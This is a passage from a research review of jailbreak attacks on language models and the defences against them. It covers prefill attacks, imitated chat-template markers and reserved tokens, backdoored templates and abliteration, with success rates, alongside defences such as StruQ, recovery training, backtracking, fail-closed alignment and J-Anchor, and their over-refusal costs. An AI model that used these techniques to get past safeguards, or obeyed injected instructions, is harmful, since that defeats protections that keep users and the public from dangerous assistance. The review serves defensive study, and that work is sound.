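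GPT-5.2 then compared the best answers from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answers higher in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited models' answers higher in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, so neither method is clearly better for an attacker. Even if a developer made an open-weight model completely resistant to prefills, people could still download an edited copy, so this resistance would have less practical benefit than the success rates suggest.

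### Two newer models

FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the February study, has since found the same weakness in newer models. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own hosted interface, which accepted prefills. The model blocked every harmful request made directly, but with a prefill the attack success rate was 99.6%.

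The prefill may not account for all of this attack's success, because the attack also used the prompt and the system message. Two jailbreaks without a prefill succeeded 100% and 99.6% of the time and took an attacker about 15 and 45 minutes, compared with 150 minutes for the attack with one. Switching off prefill would therefore have done little to protect this model.

In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported an even simpler attack in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Kimi's technical blog describes K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. When the researchers asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they started its reply with the same short text for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them.

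Repeated sampling could not produce a gap this large. With an average success rate of 0.3% per try, 115 independent tries would succeed on at most 29% of the requests (1 − 0.997^115).

In the February study, another model wrote new openings for each request, and openings that named the request did better than general ones. The Kimi jailbreak reused one text for every request, which shows that an opening can work without being specific. Once one person finds such a text, others can copy it without a second model or any skill. Kimi is an open-weight model, so its developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

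### Whether a model can tell that it didn't write the words

A model that could recognise a prefill might be able to stop, or at least warn the user afterwards. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters for this ability. They prefilled the replies to 1,085 harmful requests, let the models continue, and then asked "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

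In cases where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant the answer 25.3% of the time on average. This doesn't mean they recognised the other three quarters, since a model that disowns everything would also disown prefilled answers. The researchers therefore asked the same question about replies without a prefill and calculated

recognition gap = P(claims the reply | no prefill) − P(claims the reply | prefill)

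Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 percentage points. It claimed about 87% of its own replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps. One of them, Qwen3-4B, claimed only 5.5% of the harmful answers it gave after a prefill, which would look impressive on its own, but it also claimed few of its own replies.

Even a large gap may not mean that a model can detect who wrote the text. When the researchers prefilled replies with harmless text unrelated to the request, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had gaps within one point of zero, so the harmful content of the earlier answers seems to be why these models disowned them. The Gemma models, however, had gaps at least as large for harmless prefills as for harmful ones.

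The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the larger Qwen models nearly always said no, whether or not there had been a prefill, so their gap on this question was zero, compared with about 25 points for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

Recognition also seems to depend on the models' ability to refuse. Removing the refusal direction from six models brought all their gaps to within six points of zero. Removing a random direction also closed part of the gap in four of them, and in Qwen3-14B it worked about as well. The evidence is clearest for Gemma-3-27B, where the gap was still 17.6 points on average after removing a random direction but only 2.4 after removing the refusal direction.

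Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim then trained nine of the models to identify their own replies as theirs and prefilled ones as not theirs. All three training methods widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Most of the models also became easier to jailbreak with a prefill, and the success rate rose most for Gemma-3-27B, by 28.6 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a model uses the same weights to answer the question and to continue the prefill, so training it on one task can disrupt the other. They recommend using an independent filter instead of relying on a model's reports about itself.

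Commercial models can sometimes do better, at least on harmless topics. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice and asked the model whether all the text was its own.

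Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the inserted texts, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for inserted text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on inserted and genuine text, was 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most helpful form of questioning, it identified 95% of the texts inserted as reasoning, so the lower figures are partly due to how the researchers asked.

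Recognising a text was largely separate from resisting it. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Place of the inserted text | Recognised it but went along | Resisted without recognising it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier message | 4% | 28% |

When the text was at the start of the answer, as in an ordinary prefill, the model often continued the argument and then correctly reported that it hadn't written the beginning. This is further evidence against self-reports as a defence, because the user has the answer before the model gives the report. The model may have continued partly because a low-stakes opinion about games gave it little reason to object.

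Some apparent recognition comes from superficial clues. In longer tests with realistic tasks, the testing software added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed the results substantially. Wang and colleagues found more generally that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models recognised a text, while an unwelcome opinion mainly affected whether they resisted it. Researchers who use prefills to test safety should therefore match the model's usual style, or the model may behave differently because it has noticed the test.

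### The end of prefill on Claude

A company that hosts its own model can take the simpler step of no longer accepting prefills. Anthropic began doing this on 5 February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 without prefill support, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. According to its *Prompting best practices*, all models from Claude 4.6 onward and Claude Mythos Preview also lack prefill support.

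Anthropic says it made the change because its models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary, and it doesn't mention jailbreaks. Compatibility may also have been a reason, because prefill did not work with Anthropic's "extended thinking", in which a model reasons before it answers, and several of its newest models always have reasoning switched on. Users of these models can now only ask the model to start its reply a certain way.

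Anthropic recommends a replacement for each common use:

| Former use of prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Getting JSON or another fixed format | Structured outputs, or a plain instruction |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system message |
| Avoiding an unnecessary refusal | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks for the rest |
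| Reminding the model of something in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's message |

Avoiding refusals was a recognised use of prefill. The technique is the same whether the refused request is harmless or harmful, so a company cannot easily allow one use and block the other.

Structured outputs, the replacement for the JSON example, left their trial phase on 29 January, a week before Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The developer sends a schema (a description of the fields the answer must contain and the type of each), and Anthropic's software returns JSON that matches it. Anthropic calls the method constrained decoding, which generally means that at each step the software rules out every token that would break the schema and picks from the rest. If the price has to be a number, the model can't write "about fifty dollars" in that field. With a prefilled brace, the model could still leave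 out a field or make a mistake later in the JSON.

The change applies only to a prefill at the end of the conversation, which the model would continue. Developers can still include earlier assistant messages that the model never wrote. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised only about 9% of these messages as invented and went along with roughly two thirds of them. However, those messages concerned harmless preferences. An invented earlier message also leaves the model free to begin its next reply with a refusal.

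Many other hosted models still accept prefills. Wang and colleagues found 22 that did through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

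## Text that imitates the markers between speakers

A user who can't write the start of the reply can still type text that looks like the end of their own message and the start of someone else's. The effect depends on how the software turns those characters into tokens.

The text may be an ordinary divider with no role in the chat template, such as a row of dashes, a heading or a made-up tag. It may look like a template marker but reach the model as ordinary tokens. Or the software may convert it into the reserved token that separates speakers.

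### The same characters as one token or six

Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model, marks the start of the assistant's turn with the word "assistant" between two pairs of symbols. In an example from Willison (2024), Hugging Face's tokeniser turns this string into a single token, number 32001. With the split_special_tokens setting on, it produces six ordinary tokens instead: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. A log of the conversation would show the same characters either way.

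Suppose a student asks Phi-3-mini what this marker does and pastes it into the question. If the software mistakenly produces token 32001, the question seems to end at the marker, and the rest looks like the start of the model's own reply. An attacker could use the same error to pass off their own words as a system message. If the software produces the six ordinary tokens instead, the model receives a question about a piece of text. This makes the attack harder because ordinary tokens can't create a real boundary, but some models still treat text that looks like a boundary as if it were one.

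Tokenisers for downloaded models usually convert marker text in a user's message into the reserved token by default, which is unsafe. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) examined 256 tokenisers from popular open-weight models. Every one that could be analysed did this, and 99.6% also did it when the text went through the function that applies the chat template.

### How much the reserved token adds

Chang and colleagues found that wrapping an injected instruction in a model's own chat template raised its success rate from 5% to 32% in one test of AI agents. The increase could be because the text looks like a new message or because it contains reserved tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* by keeping the text identical and changing only how the tokeniser encoded the markers.

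In their main test, an agent read the result of a tool, and the result contained an attacker's instruction set out as a new system message. The attack succeeded if the agent then called the attacker's tool. Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens also made the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might affect the model by itself. The researchers therefore added a control that kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere, so that both versions had the same length. They then calculated

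gap = success rate in the control − success rate with the markers split

The table shows success rates for 400 cases in which the attacker's tool would do direct harm. In the last column, plain words such as "System:" replace the markers.

| Model | Reserved tokens | Control | Ordinary tokens | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
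| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

The extra length made almost no difference. On three of the models, the reserved tokens accounted for 58 to 60 percentage points. Without those tokens, the imitated markers did slightly worse than plain words on Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, so resembling real markers gave the attacker no advantage on those two models.

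Qwen3-8B had a gap of only 8 points. This model reasons before it acts, and it seems to infer from the text that a new message has begun. When the researchers switched its reasoning off, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8%, while the rate with reserved tokens rose slightly. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens therefore protects a model less if the model can infer the imitated structure by reasoning.

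An earlier study by Deng and colleagues found no effect on Qwen3-8B, where splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result, but also found that the same split lowered the rate of completed attacks by 54 points. They attribute the earlier result to a measure stuck near its maximum. In their reproduction, they started the tool call for the model and recorded only which tool it would name, so the measure could not capture cases where the model would have made no call.

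The effect comes from what the model has learned about reserved tokens. During training, a model learns an input vector for each token. When the researchers replaced the markers' vectors in Llama-3.1-8B with the vector of a different reserved token, the attack still succeeded 96.1% of the time. It succeeded only 58.4% of the time when they instead used the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out each marker. In three pairs of models, the chat version gave more weight to reserved markers than the base version did, as one would expect if these markers appear in chat training only at real boundaries between messages.

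These results concern injected instructions rather than harmful requests by the user. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting reserved tokens made existing jailbreaks more successful. But they did not compare the two encodings on jailbreaks, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

### Whether plain dividers matter

There is no good evidence that a plain visual divider weakens refusals on its own. The closest tests also used injected instructions. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to the end of a document and checked whether a Llama and a Mistral model followed it. With nothing in front of the instruction, the Llama model followed it 6% of the time and the Mistral model 5%. With extra line breaks or tabs in front, the rates were 2% and 4%.

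Dividers made a large difference when they were part of an imitated conversation. The researchers put a fake answer to the developer's question in the document, followed by the new instruction, and set both off with headings. When the headings matched the ones in the developer's prompt, Llama and Mistral both followed the instruction 96% of the time. With unrelated headings or tags, the rates were 29% for Llama and 71% for Mistral. The matching headings were ordinary text, but the models had learned in training that they separated instructions, documents and answers, so a heading's effect depends on the model's training.

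Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, found that headings naming a speaker did little to make models follow injected instructions. GPT-4o mini followed 88% of them both with these headings and without any markers. GPT-4.1 mini followed 88% with headings and 100% without, and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none in either case. With one style of imitated template marker, GPT-4o mini followed only 15%. Each version also used its own style of marker for the developer's instructions, so the attacker's text was not the only thing that changed.

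Dividers can also affect how well a model does a task. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), the character that separates worked examples in a prompt changes benchmark scores, and telling the model which character to expect raised average scores by 1.5% to 27.9%. In *Think in Sentences* (2026), punctuation and arbitrary symbols added between sentences had inconsistent effects. A divider in a jailbreak could therefore change the quality of the answer without changing how often the model refuses.

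To measure a divider's effect on refusals, researchers would have to remove only the divider from a jailbreak and keep every word. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) comes close, because it tests all eight combinations of including or omitting the persona, the scenario and the output instructions. But it adds or removes each of these parts whole, so it can't show what a line or heading inside one contributes.

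### How far refusals depend on the template

Leong and colleagues argue that models decide whether to refuse partly at the template tokens after the user's message. If so, damaging the template should weaken refusals, and two studies from 2024 found that it did. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that a model learns to expect a fixed template, but the person running it doesn't have to use that template. When they left out all the template's marks, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 50.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 22.9% to 55.6% on Mistral 7B, but only from 0% to 12.7% on Llama 2 7B.

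A complete template from a different company was much less effective. With OpenAI's template, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the requests and Mistral to 9.0%, fewer than with Mistral's own template. Vicuna was an exception, at 37.9%. So for some models, the attack depends more on text that looks like a conversation than on the exact markers used in training.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the success of prefills to the same vulnerability. This explanation is less convincing because a prefill can leave the whole template intact. Further training on both kinds of attack reduced their success rates against Vicuna to 6.4% or less, but it also lowered the model's score on a general conversation test from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10.

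Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found that adding one character to the end of the template could stop some models from refusing. They tested eight small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. Vicuna's harmful-answer rate rose from 3% to 100%, and five other models also did worse, though some only slightly. Llama 2 stayed at 0%, and Llama 3 reached 3%.

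Their explanation fits the shallow-alignment account. In training data, this character often comes just before a number when it appears as a separate token. The affected models tended to start a numbered list, and a reply that starts as a list rarely turns into a refusal. Both studies used models that are now old. Most of these attacks also need control over the template, which someone typing in a chat window doesn't have.

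In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested which part of the template matters. They removed parts of it from the prompts of three small chat models and measured the share of harmful answers to HarmBench requests. The table shows results for the original models, before any distillation.

| Model | Full template | No start or end marks | No speaker marks | Request alone |
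|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Every removal made every model less safe. Llama was least safe with no template. Gemma and Qwen were least safe when only the speaker marks were missing, so removing part of the template can do more harm than removing all of it.

The study mainly examined how distillation affects safety. Distillation with the chat template raised the HarmBench rates to 39.8% for Llama, 19.6% for Gemma and 30.8% for Qwen, even though the training data were harmless. No single part of the template explained the loss of safety in all three families. If the models had only come to react badly to one part, removing it should have made them as safe as the originals. Without the start and end marks, the distilled models were still 6 to 9 points worse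 than the originals under the same conditions. Without the speaker marks, the distilled Llama and Gemma models were still worse, while the Qwen model was 3 points better.

Leaving the template out during distillation but using it afterwards did less harm. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Gemma's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training with the template, but only to 19.2% after training without it. The refusal direction inside the models also changed much less. This is only a partial remedy, because Llama's HarmBench rate still rose from 12.2% to 29.8%, and models trained without the template learned less from their teachers.

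### Keeping user text out of the structure

The most direct defence against imitated markers is to encode text from users, documents and tools so that it can't produce reserved tokens. The split_special_tokens setting does this, but only for tokens that the model's files list as special. Many models also have structural tokens that their files list as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, and a typed copy of one of these is still encoded as the real token.

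Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 tokeniser configurations. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 models, the setting missed some of the tokens that mark tool calls, tool results or reasoning. *Nameless Tokenization* found a gap of some kind in 56.2% of the models it examined. Zhan and colleagues also built a fake tool result using only reserved tokens that the setting missed. Its success rate was 9 to 20 points higher than that of the same text in ordinary tokens. The setting did nothing to stop this attack, which was weaker than one using a fake system message.

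A developer should therefore test the setting after switching it on. The test should send the text of every structural token the model uses through the software, as if it came from a user or a tool, and check that no reserved token comes out. It should also include accents, leading spaces and emoji. Calling the core of the tokeniser directly looks like a shortcut and handles the markers correctly, but it deletes emoji without warning.

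Zhan and colleagues offer an encoder that processes trusted and untrusted text separately and does not look for reserved tokens in the untrusted part, so imitated markers there are treated as ordinary text. It changed nothing in 562 ordinary tool outputs, since none contained marker text. To use it, the developer has to know which parts of the input are untrusted. Even with full coverage, attackers who searched for other spellings came within 2 to 12 points of their original success rates.

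Software can also reject text that contains markers. OpenAI's tokeniser library, tiktoken, raises an error by default when it finds text that matches a reserved token, because such tokens "can be used to trick a model", according to a copy of the code hosted by GeneNetwork. This is safe but inconvenient for anyone who writes about language models. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, the user krzysztop reports that they could not use files from a course on language models because the files contained the markers. Encoding the text as ordinary tokens would have avoided the problem.

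### Structured queries and escaping

Chen and colleagues combined reserved tokens with training. Their system, StruQ, accepts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data separately and joins them with reserved delimiters. A filter first deletes any copies of these delimiters from the data. It repeats this until none remain, because deleting one copy can join the text on either side into another.

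The researchers then trained the model to ignore instructions in the data. Half the training examples were normal. Most of the rest had an extra instruction in the data, either by itself or after a fake answer with imitated delimiters. The correct response always followed only the developer's instruction.

The success rate of attacks with exact copies of the usual delimiters fell from 96% to 0% on both Llama and Mistral, and the rate for near copies fell from 96% to 1%. Attacks that a program had optimised for each case were harder to stop. The strongest still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral, down from 97% and 99%. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed.

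StruQ protects a developer from untrusted data. It would help less against a jailbreak in a chat window, where the user's message is the instruction the model is supposed to follow. Reserved delimiters can stop the user from imitating a system message, but the model still needs safety tuning to refuse a harmful request in the user's message.

Template software may only partly handle this, though some developers may believe it does so fully. Handlebars, a popular program for filling in templates, "escapes" inserted text by default, replacing certain characters with harmless codes. This escaping was designed for web pages, so it covers only the characters that are dangerous there. Rashidi found that it broke three of the study's six marker styles completely and part of a fourth, but left the other two unchanged.

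The effect on attacks was correspondingly small. Escaping reduced the share of injected instructions that GPT-4o mini followed from 68% to 54%, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo followed from 97% to 91%. For GPT-4.1 mini, the difference could have been due to chance. The markers reached these hosted models as ordinary text, so escaping might help more in software that would otherwise turn them into reserved tokens. Leaving it on has no drawback, but a developer still has to check that it covers the markers the model uses.

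### The template as a safeguard

A chat template is a small program that runs before the model reads anything, so a developer can use it to add protection. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) wrote templates that remove speaker markers from the user's text and label that text as untrusted. Combined with a system prompt about safety, these templates raised refusals of malicious prompts by 12.5% on average compared with the models' normal set-up. None of the models refused anything in the benign test set.

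This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers tested one model per family and took the malicious prompts from Shen and colleagues' 2023 collection. The benign prompts were reading-comprehension questions, which a model has little reason to refuse. Harmless questions about sensitive subjects would test over-refusal better. The 12.5% is also for the template and the system prompt together, so the template's own share is unknown and may be smaller.

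An attacker can also exploit the template's position. Most of the study concerns templates altered to insert hidden instructions when a certain phrase appears. Across 18 models, these templates cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag the altered files. Developers who download a model from a third party should therefore compare its template with the original maker's version before using it.

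## Making models refuse after a compliant start

The remaining option for open-weight models, and for hosted services that keep prefill, is to make the model recover from a bad start. If the maths tutor's reply already starts with "The answer is", the tutor should still be able to continue with "something you can work out. What is 17 × 20?" It is hard to make a model abandon harmful answers without making it abandon harmless ones too.

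### Training on answers that change course

Qi and colleagues proposed the basic method in 2024, alongside their evidence for shallow alignment. Each of their "safety recovery examples" consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They put the first k tokens of h at the start of the reply and trained the model to continue with r. In half of the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100.

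The resulting text is barely coherent, as if a tutor wrote "The answer is 4 I can't give out final answers." Ordinary safety data contains almost no text like this.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless instructions x′ and the model's own earlier answers y to them. The training minimised the average of

α · [−log P(r | x, h_1 ... h_k)] + (1 − α) · [−log P(y | x′)]

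with α = 0.2. The first term rewards refusing after a harmful start, but never rewards writing the start itself. The second keeps the model's answers to harmless instructions close to what they were.

The success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% for five-token prefills and from 57.0% to 4.5% for 40-token prefills. Both lengths are within the range the model had trained on. Machine-optimised suffixes still succeeded on 18.4% of the same requests, down from 36.5%. The model answered ordinary instructions nearly as well as before. It beat an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8% before the training.

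Ordinary instructions are a poor test of over-refusal because models mostly over-refuse harmless questions that sound harmful, such as where to shoot a good photo. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports results for five models on 50 such questions from a test set called XSTest. After recovery training, Llama 3 8B answered 26% of them, down from 98%, although it still answered 97% of ordinary instructions. The share of XSTest questions answered fell from 72% to 30% for Llama 2 7B and from 98% to 40% for Gemma 2 2B.

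After the training, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B still answered nearly all the questions. But the training made Gemma 2 9B only slightly safer. Six prompt-based jailbreaks succeeded 39.6% of the time on average, down from 47.5%.

### What the refusal phrase teaches

The stock phrases in training refusals may be one cause of over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a statement ("I can't help with that") and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned the base versions of four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered the harmless questions in XSTest and the harmful requests in AdvBench.

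| Refusals in the training data | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 58% | 3% |
| Statement after the rationale | 60% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 2% |
| Generic rationale | 66% | 3% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 4% |

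Kim and Kim's explanation is that a stock phrase fits every harmful request equally well, so the model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains a word like "shoot". To write a rationale about a particular request, the model has to use more of the request's meaning. But when Mistral-7B trained on rationales alone, it answered slightly more harmful requests: 4% of the AdvBench requests instead of 1%, and 6% of a second harmful set instead of 0%.

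This suggests that recovery training could use refusals that explain the problem instead of stock apologies. But late refusal statements in Kim and Kim's data follow an explanation, while refusals in recovery examples follow part of a harmful answer. Developers would therefore have to test separately whether recovery examples that explain the refusal still protect against prefills.

### Recovery examples in the prompt

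Developers can also show a model how to change course without retraining it, by putting worked examples in the prompt. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of example on nine open-weight chat models, using six-token prefills. Each example paired a harmful question with a reply that either refused immediately or started agreeably, then turned with the word "however" and declined.

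Examples of immediate refusal hardly helped most models. On Vicuna 13B, the attack's success rate on AdvBench was 91.3% without examples and 86.0% with immediate refusals, but only 4.0% with varied examples of replies that start to comply and then refuse. This makes sense because an immediate refusal shows the model how to begin a reply, and a prefill has already fixed the beginning.

The protection was patchy. On Mistral 7B, prefills still succeeded 24.8% of the time with four tokens and 63.1% with six. The examples also helped much less on SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider range of harmful requests. They lowered the success rate there only from 64.4% to 49.1% on Vicuna 13B and from 42.0% to 37.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers combined the prefill with one of three well-known jailbreak prompts, the success rate on Vicuna 7B rose from 10% to between 72% and 78%.

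The "no free lunch" in the title refers to over-refusal. Xue and colleagues found that the examples made most of the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests, and that larger models did no better. They suspect models see too few texts with this kind of turn during pretraining. A simpler possibility is that a prompt full of harmful questions and refusals makes the next question look suspicious too.

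### Going back and replacing a passage

Recovery training leaves the harmful start in the reply and adds a refusal after it. An earlier alternative, resetting, gives the model a special token that discards the whole reply. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that discarding everything is wasteful when a model has written several good pages and one offensive sentence. Their method, backtracking, replaces only the faulty passage.

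The model learns to write a special token when its reply contains a violation, copy the offending passage, write a second special token and then give a safe replacement. It can then continue the answer. The software has to hide the copied passage, or the user would see it twice.

The researchers had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers as training data. The answers started appropriately but became harmful partway through, and the same model wrote the corrections. The smaller models were trained to produce only the corrections, not the harmful text before them. The researchers also included exercises from general instruction and maths datasets to try to preserve the models' other abilities.

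Sel and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 and two Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On their own set of 100 prefills, which began helpfully and then started a toxic passage, the ordinary chat versions continued unsafely in 52–69% of cases and the versions with backtracking in 6–9%. On the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues had collected, backtracking lowered the rates from 61–77% to 5–6%.

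The study assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and knows how the defence works, but can't use the special tokens or change how likely the model is to write them. These limits are realistic for a model on a company's own servers. Someone running a downloaded copy controls the probability of every token, so the defence would offer little protection against them. Sel and colleagues present adjustable tokens as an advantage, because a developer could have a separate token for each safety policy and make a token less likely for someone who needs fewer corrections, such as a medical researcher.

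### Several independent ways to refuse

Fail-closed alignment addresses a different weakness, which is that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations. The name comes from engineering, where a system fails closed if a fault makes it block things instead of letting them through. A jailbreak that scrambles the request's word order worked on Gemma 2 9B 82% of the time both before and after recovery training. The jailbreak suppressed the refusal direction by 96%, and when the researchers restored that direction, the success rate fell to zero.

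The training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* has ten rounds. In each round, the researchers search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model and add it to those they have already found. They then remove all of these directions from every activation vector while the model reads harmful requests:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is the activation vector, and the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far. If h were (3, 4) and the only direction were (1, 0), h′ would be (0, 4). The researchers trained the model to refuse with these directions removed, so it had to find another way to refuse. They used 5,000 harmful requests, and 4,700 harmless ones on which the model had to stay close to its original predictions.

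Removing all ten directions from the finished Llama 3 8B model raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. The same removal raised the rate to 97% in a version whose training had removed just one direction at a time. Across five models, six prompt-based jailbreaks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time against this method, compared with 11.1% against recovery training. The method also held up better against repeated attempts. When each request was tried in 7,200 random variations, at least one variation worked for 14% of the requests on Llama 2 7B, compared with 58% after recovery training and 98% for the original model.

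Prefills were a harder test because the training contained none. The researchers started the replies with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable answer. Averaged over all models and lengths, the success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B stayed at or below 5.5%, while Llama 3 8B remained at 83.5% to 87.5%. Without it, the average would be about 6%.

Llama 3 8B also had the lowest success rate for jailbreaks through the prompt, at 0.5%. So a model can have many independent ways of refusing at the start of its reply but not use them once the reply is under way. The researchers conclude that some models may need training on prefills as well.

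The method caused less over-refusal than recovery training on most models. Llama 3 8B still answered 92% of the XSTest questions and Gemma 2 2B answered 88%, but the rate fell from 100% to 76% for Gemma 2 9B and from 72% to 46% for Llama 2 7B. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its training data included 200 other questions from XSTest. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as recovery training.

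### Restoring the refusal signal during the reply

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) intervene while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. They first used a "Jacobian lens", which estimates which words an internal state makes more likely, to track two signals as a model read a prefill. The refusal signal was based on words such as "sorry", and the harm signal on words such as "illegal". Both weakened as the prefill got longer. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless conversations, but the harm signal had not.

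This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' evidence that a model still registers the harm while writing a harmful answer. J-Anchor uses the model's state just before the reply, which the prefill can't affect, as a reference point or "anchor". It works in three steps:

1. At the template's word for "assistant", the software reads both signals and expresses them in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. If neither signal is high enough (the threshold is 0.75, averaged over three layers), it leaves the request alone.
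2. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal, target = ρ · max(refusal, harm), where ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model.
3. As the model reads the prefill and writes its continuation, the software checks the refusal signal at every token. If the signal is too low, it changes the activations to make up the difference.

If the refusal signal is 2.0 and the harm signal 1.5 before the reply, and ρ is 3, the target is 6.0. If the refusal signal then drops to 0.5 after ten tokens of prefill, the software adds 5.5. The target is two or three times the original refusal signal, although the researchers describe this as restoring the signal.

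They tested four open-weight models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off where available. A fixed opening succeeded on 54% to 89% of requests without the defence and on at most 5% with it. Prefills of 500 tokens succeeded on 82% to 94% of requests without the defence, but with it on at most 2.5% for three models and 11.5% for Qwen3-8B.

Over-refusal on harmless XSTest questions rose by only 0 to 4 percentage points, and accuracy on maths problems stayed close to the original. The check in step 1 is essential for this. Without it, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 87% to 43%, with almost no gain in safety.

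The same check is also the defence's main weakness. In one test, an attacker adapted its messages over several turns, and a 500-token prefill followed the conversation. Fourteen of 100 attempts succeeded, and in 13 of them the defence had never switched on, because no message had looked harmful enough. An attacker who knew about J-Anchor would presumably concentrate on this check. The software also has to run alongside the model, so it can protect a hosted service but not a copy that somebody runs without it.

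### Defences designed for open-weight models

Some developers have tried to build protection into a model's weights so that it survives after people download the model, mainly to guard against harmful fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two such defences, TAR and SEAM, against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to prefer refusals even after it. SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities.

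The conference abstract *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two simple attacks raised success rates on defended models from under 10% to between 16% and 97% (the full paper puts the top of the range at 96%). The attacks were a prefill that began every response with the same general opening, and abliteration, which deletes the refusal direction. The table shows the results of each attack separately for Llama 3.1 8B.

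| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
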